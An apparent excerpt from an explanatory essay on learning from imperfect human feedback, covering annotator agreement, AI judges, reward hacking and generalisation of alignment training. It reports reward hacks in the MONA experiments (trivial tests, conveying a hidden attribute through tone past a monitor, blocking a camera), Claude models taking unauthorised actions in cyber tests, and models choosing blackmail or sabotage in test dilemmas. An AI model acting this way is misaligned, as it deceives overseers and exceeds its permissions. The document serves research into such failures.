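The top two rows and the bottom two come from different studies and aren't directly comparable. For markings and corrections, the figures measure agreement on how much of each sentence was wrong, not on which words were wrong.

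The 2018 study found that raters agreed with each other almost equally on comparisons and ratings, although people often assume comparisons are more reliable. Some of the disagreement in ratings arose because some people are stricter than others, and adjusting for each person's average and spread raised agreement from 0.23 to 0.28. Keeping only the eight most self-consistent raters raised it to 0.51. The same kind of filtering for comparisons left five people, with an agreement of 0.39. People found long sentences with one serious error hard to rate, and pairs of similarly bad translations hard to compare.

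Ratings were also more useful for training. A reward model trained on them predicted translation errors better than one trained on comparisons, and reinforcement learning with it raised the BLEU score from 27.0 to 28.1, against 27.8 for comparisons. So even fairly unreliable feedback can improve a model, but *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) warns that noise in real users' feedback can prevent learning altogether. An attempt to learn from 148,000 star ratings from a shopping site's users failed, and the researchers blamed unreliable ratings.

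In the 2020 study, correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking its errors. People were more consistent when correcting, but they also changed things that weren't wrong. They left 26% of sentences untouched when marking errors and only 0.3% when correcting. Correctors also missed errors that read smoothly, such as "Caboano", the translation system's mistaken version of "cadnano", the name of a program. Marking couldn't capture missing words, because there was nothing to highlight.

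Fine-tuning on either markings or corrections raised the BLEU score from 23.9 to 24.6. With a fifth as many corrections, which took about as much work as all the markings, the score reached only 24.1. In this study, markings therefore improved the model more per hour of work than corrections did, even though agreement was low for markings and higher for corrections. Whether corrections are worth the effort depends on how much more work a correction takes than a demonstrated step, but these figures show that corrections should also be compared with markings, which take less work.

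### Finding the wrong step

A translated sentence can be read at a glance. When people judge long solutions, they agree much more on whether something is wrong than on where it went wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) studied solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to difficult physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. In a pilot, six annotators judged 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They named the same first wrong step only 43% of the time, and came within one step of each other 64% of the time. The largest source of disagreement was how to treat an approach that the model tries and then abandons.

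Final answers aren't a perfect standard either. Of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible. A learner trained on that answer key would lose credit for getting those questions right.

Annotators' agreement on steps varies with the task. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), three evaluators who were told to mark an error when in doubt agreed on about 91% of their judgments of reasoning steps in puzzles. Two physicians in *MedPRMBench* (2026) agreed on 85% of step labels (0.69 after correcting for chance), though both started from the same machine-generated labels. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), an expert and a reviewer largely agreed on which passages of Arabic answers were false, with an overlap score of 0.88 out of 1. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) asked three annotators to find the decisive error in each agent run. Their chance-corrected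 agreement was 0.91 on the customer-service tasks in τ²-Bench, but 0.67 on the software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

Good step labels are also slow to produce. *Hard2Verify* (2025) collected labels for solutions to frontier mathematics problems from annotators, most of whom had advanced degrees in the subject. With three rounds of review, the work took over 500 hours.

### What AI judges take from the answer key

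AI judges cost less, but they can make the same mistake across an entire data set. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models check 237 physics solutions for errors, with and without the correct final answer. Having the answer raised the models' balanced accuracy from 64% to 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions caught and the share of sound ones passed, so guessing scores 50%. With the answer, the models caught 30 percentage points more of the solutions whose final answers were wrong. They showed no sign of improvement on solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning, although there were only 24 of these.

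The researchers then gave seven of the judges false answer keys. When the key matched a solution's wrong answer, the judges flagged errors 66 percentage points less often than with the true key. When the key contradicted a sound solution, they flagged errors 58 points more often. In 83% of these new false alarms, they placed the supposed error in the middle of the reasoning rather than at the final answer. A wrong answer key can therefore produce false step labels throughout a solution that look as if someone had checked each step.

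### Experts checking expert-level work

Human experts also struggle when the work is hard enough. The medical part of FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues' collection of expert-annotated errors, consists mainly of exam questions that an early version of GPT-4 answered wrongly. Clinicians read the model's long answers, could search the internet, and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. They still chose the official answer only a little more than half the time.

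The researchers kept the 222 questions on which at least one of two clinicians agreed with the official answer and measured how well a single clinician could judge the model's work. The clinician accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 56% of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy was 58%, lower than the 72% that rejecting every answer would have scored. The clinician's account of what was wrong matched the reference explanation in only 34% of the flawed cases.

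These errors tend towards accepting what the model wrote. One clinician agreed with the model 69% of the time on the first 149 questions, when none of the clinicians knew how badly it had done. After learning that it was right on only 20% of the questions, that clinician agreed with it 58% of the time and matched the official answers more often. The other clinicians, as a group, didn't change.

People also find flaws harder to spot when the conclusion is right. In the same project, programmers were right 98% of the time about whether a piece of code solved a problem. But when they read an explanation that reached the right verdict on the code for the wrong reasons, they identified the reference flaw only 26% of the time. Recchia and colleagues caution that some of these cases may be ambiguous. Experts also often disagree about single sentences. Two doctors reviewed arguments about surgery,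 and for 44% of the sentences that drew an objection, only one doctor objected.

### Which errors each signal tolerates

Random slips in demonstrations are tolerable only if there are few per report, but the overseer can proofread the demonstrations before the learner trains on them. Reducing the slip rate from 2% to 0.2% lowers the worst-case factor for 1,000 steps from about 600 million to about 7. This favours careful demonstrations over a larger number of hasty ones, at least for long tasks.

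A model can learn from corrections that contain frequent mistakes if the mistakes follow no consistent pattern, but it also picks up the corrector's habits. If an analyst rewrites acceptable sentences, the model learns her taste along with her knowledge. Marking errors without rewriting them reduces this problem and takes less time, but it doesn't show the model what to write instead. For long arguments, it also seems sensible to ask people roughly where an error is, since they agree on that more often than on the exact step.

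A learner can still learn from final judgments that contain random errors. If the analyst reverses 20% of her verdicts regardless of a report's content, good reports pass 80% of the time and bad ones 20%, so writing good reports is still the best strategy. The learner just needs more verdicts to detect the difference. Even the clinician's judgments favour correct answers on average, at 92% to 56%. But if the clinician accepts one kind of flawed argument every time, a learner that uses it will get full marks.

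More reviewers help if they make different mistakes. Three independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time reach the right majority verdict 90% of the time, while three who always make the same mistakes stay at 80%. The clinicians were in between. If their errors had been independent, both of the clinicians assigned to a question would have missed the official answer about 22% of the time, but both missed it 30% of the time. A second opinion therefore helped less than their individual accuracy would suggest. This doesn't prove that they shared misconceptions, because some questions are harder than others and some official answers may be wrong. When every reviewer makes the same mistake, such as confusing micrograms with milligrams, the learner needs evidence from outside their judgment, like a laboratory measurement.

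## Does matching the overseer make a model aligned?

An aligned model does what the people responsible for it would want, including in situations they didn't foresee. Suppose training succeeds and the learner has almost no regret against the analyst. This implies alignment only under three assumptions, any of which can fail: the analyst's behaviour and scores are right, a small average loss rules out a disaster, and the learner acts the same way on tasks it never trained on.

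### When the overseer's score is wrong

A mistake adds to regret only if the overseer would have avoided it or given it a lower score. If the analyst always averages lead levels over the wrong wells, a learner that does the same has zero regret.

Training on final scores can add errors that the analyst would never make herself but doesn't notice in a draft. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers wouldn't want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) focuses on hacks that take several steps. For example, the analyst might check the later chapters against a list of requirements that the learner wrote on page 2. A short, undemanding list brings no reward on page 2, but it lets almost any later chapter pass.

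In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner favours the action with the highest value of

$$r(s_h,a_h)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k>h} r(s_k,a_k)\Big].$$

The second term passes later rewards back to earlier steps, so the undemanding list gets credit for the chapters it lets through. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces that term with the overseer's approval:

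$$r(s_h,a_h)+r^{A}(s_h,a_h).$$

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much a step will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing what the step led to. The learner can still carry out long plans, but it has no incentive to take a step whose usefulness she can't see. To earn her approval, the undemanding list would have to look useful on page 2.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments designed to allow hacks. Both methods received the same rewards, but only ordinary training let later rewards influence earlier steps.

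In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judging model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the Flash model learned to write trivial tests, such as ten with the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, more thorough tests.

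In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training still reached a score that should have been impossible without knowing the nationality, because the model had learned to convey it through tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. MONA scored about as well as a model can without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

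The third was a grid on which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

These tests are small and artificial. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each, and the researchers had to tell the coding model to write incorrect solutions so that training had something to improve.

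### Approval and the overseer's values

A learner that looks only one step ahead can still do well if the approval is accurate. Suppose approval equals the score the overseer would earn from the next state onward. Reward plus approval then equals Q^E, the overseer's value for the action, and MONA chooses the action with the highest value. By the performance difference lemma, the learner scores at least as well as the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a one-step improvement on the expert, and imitation as a zero-step improvement.

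AggreVaTe uses the same values but measures them by having the overseer finish the sequence, which MONA rules out. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on a frozen model's decision after reading the rewritten application. The hack returned because the learner found a tone that swayed the frozen model. Finishing the sequence gives a better estimate of a step's value when the final score is right, but lets the learner exploit the score when it is wrong. That weakness would also affect LOLS and Math-Shepherd, which score each step by completing the sequence from there.

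Relying on the overseer's foresight limits what the learner can discover. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, its 37th move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate, but in January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. In a less restrictive version, the overseer judges how useful a step will be if the learner takes the later steps, since people can often judge a plan they couldn't have made. This version should also keep a weak learner off the narrow cliff road that only the expert can drive.

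A learner can also game approval by making a single step look better than it is, for example by flattering the analyst. In the programming task, it could write code that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the stored answers. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a trick within one step is usually easier to detect than one spread over several, and that designers can make the steps small enough for the overseer to judge. This argument is convincing for a few lines of code but less convincing for expert work, given that clinicians accepted 56% of a model's wrong medical answers when they read them one at a time. MONA also removes only the incentive for multi-step hacks, so a model could still stumble on one, or carry one out because of a disposition it acquired elsewhere in training.

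### What an average can hide

Suppose the learner's regret is 0.1 points out of 100. It might lose 0.1 points on every report through slightly clumsy wording. It would have the same regret if it wrote 999 reports exactly as the analyst would, then scored zero on the next because it emailed a false warning to every household in town while working on it. At a million tasks a day, the second learner would send 1,000 false warnings daily.

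A score that stops at zero also treats the false warning as no worse than a blank report. If the analyst considers it 10,000 times as bad, it should lose a million points instead of 100. To keep the average loss from false warnings below 0.1 points, the learner would then have to send them less than once in 10 million tasks. In the earlier example with a million deterministic policies, about 17,000 demonstrations are enough to limit departures from the analyst to one report in 1,000, but limiting them to one in 10 million takes about 168 million demonstrations.

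Testing has the same problem. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of missing a failure that occurs on average once in 1,000 tasks. To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in 10 million, the learner would have to complete about 30 million tasks without a failure.

Severe acts do happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In a fourth, during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and in the first three cases they could reach the internet only because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to its own operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning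 and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A score that measures only task completion can't penalise a harmful act that helps complete the task.

### From training tasks to new ones

Corrections cover the states that the learner reaches on its training tasks, with no guarantee for other kinds of task. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, is most concerned about situations in which an AI could successfully act against its overseers, which he calls "dangerous inputs". The learner has to behave well on these inputs after training on safe ones. DAgger handles unfamiliar states by letting the learner enter them and then correcting it, but this is unacceptable if the first mistake could be irreversible.

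In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how far alignment training generalizes. Their tests placed older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option after different kinds of fine-tuning.

| Training examples | Tokens | Harmful choices |
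|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Claude refuses in similar dilemmas | About 30 million | 15% |
| Claude refuses and discusses the ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on plain demonstrations of the right choice helped surprisingly little, even though the training dilemmas closely resembled the test. Demonstrations with better reasoning improved test results much more. However, Kutasov and colleagues report that training on test-like dilemmas didn't reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. The model trained to give advice did best on the audits' overall measure of misaligned behaviour, although in its training examples the user, not the model, had to act.

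Other material far from the test also helped. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The benefits of the constitution training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Even adding unused tools to ordinary chat exercises helped slightly, presumably because it made the exercises look more like an agent's work.

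Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone. Their comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of giving reasons. To get the better refusals, they gave the model that wrote them extra instructions, such as to be transparent and leave final decisions to humans, then deleted those instructions before training. The instructions could have changed more about the refusals than the explanations. For the advice data, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without it, the rate of harmful choices rose to 19%. The researchers also don't expect these methods to prevent reward hacking in environments that reward it.

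Later evidence is mixed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These findings are compatible, because a fix for deception can carry over to new tests of deception without preventing a kind of failure that nobody has yet measured.

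### Feedback in words

An overseer's choice is usually consistent with many rules. If the analyst deletes a sentence that names a family with high lead levels, the learner might conclude that reports shouldn't contain names, or that they shouldn't mention high readings. If she explains that the family hasn't agreed to be identified, she rules out both. Her reason also applies to reports on other subjects, such as school attendance.

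*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much different kinds of feedback can speed up learning. In its example, the learner must find a hidden sequence of correct steps. With 20 steps and 10 options for each, the paper's measure of difficulty has these orders of magnitude.

| What the overseer reveals | Difficulty |
|---|---|
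| Whether every step is right | 10²⁰ |
| Where the first mistake is | 200 |
| How to correct the first mistake | 20 |
| The whole solution | Constant |

The measure, called the transfer eluder dimension, is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain to the learner after feedback on the earlier ones.

The HELiX algorithm does not observe rewards. It keeps every hypothesis about the task that fits the feedback so far. If one action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, HELiX takes it; otherwise, it takes the action with the highest predicted reward under any of them. Total regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the bound on average regret halves when the number of rounds increases sixteenfold. Language models running an approximate version of HELiX played Battleship and Minesweeper better than the same models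 using standard step-by-step reasoning.

The guarantee requires the learner to know what each hypothesis implies about rewards and to recognise when feedback contradicts a hypothesis. It also requires the true hypothesis to fit the feedback at least as well as any other, on average. An analyst who always confuses micrograms with milligrams violates the last condition, because her explanations fit the wrong hypothesis better. Explaining feedback in words therefore doesn't remove a shared blind spot. Using several AI critics may not remove it either, since Tayal and colleagues report that debate between models with the same biases leads to redundant agreement.

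An overseer can also use verbal feedback to state a requirement that the learner shouldn't trade against other qualities. In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026), feedback can identify the requirements an answer violates, and the learner mainly tries to find a region of answers that meet all the requirements. A rule against emailing residents without permission is better expressed as this kind of requirement than as a deduction from a score, because good writing elsewhere could offset the deduction.

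A model also has to apply what it learned from criticism when nobody is there to criticise it. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning taught models to revise well after criticism but hardly improved their first attempts. They therefore trained the model to produce its revised answer directly from the original prompt.

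GRPO would compare revised answers with one another. But if 95% of revisions succeed, all eight in a group succeed 66% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Song and colleagues instead compare each revision with the average first attempt. In their second method, the model learns to predict the criticism. Both methods beat strong baselines on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. Those tasks test ability, so the results don't show whether criticism of a harmful act carries over to different harmful acts.

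A model may also learn to give good reasons without acting on them. After the constitution training, Kutasov and colleagues' models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Reading a model's reasoning may become less informative, too. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

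### Why a match with a trusted overseer is still valuable

Matching the analyst's whole behaviour limits harmful acts that nobody thought to list. If she would never email a false warning, any report in which the learner emails one departs from her behaviour. With 17,000 demonstrations and a million policies, such departures occur in at most about one report in 1,000. If she varies her choices, the Hellinger bound still limits anything she would never do to about one report in 500. These limits cover all such acts combined, but they are too high for a catastrophic act. Training on a score gives no comparable limit, because it encourages any act that raises the score, including acts she would never commit.

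A learner can also match the overseer without knowing which goal she has in mind. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, study a learner that sees demonstrations but no rewards. They ask how many demonstrations it needs to learn one policy that competes with the demonstrator under every reward function in a finite class. If the learner may give two or more responses and only the best counts, the worst-case number grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε², where ε is the allowed shortfall. For a shortfall of 1%, that is on the order of 100 demonstrations instead of 10,000, ignoring other factors. The demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal. In practice, though, someone has to recognise the best response.

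The guarantee also lets people concentrate on checking the overseer, and they can start before training. If they find that the analyst has been averaging the wrong wells, she can correct her reports and they can retrain the learner. The same bound then applies to her corrected method.
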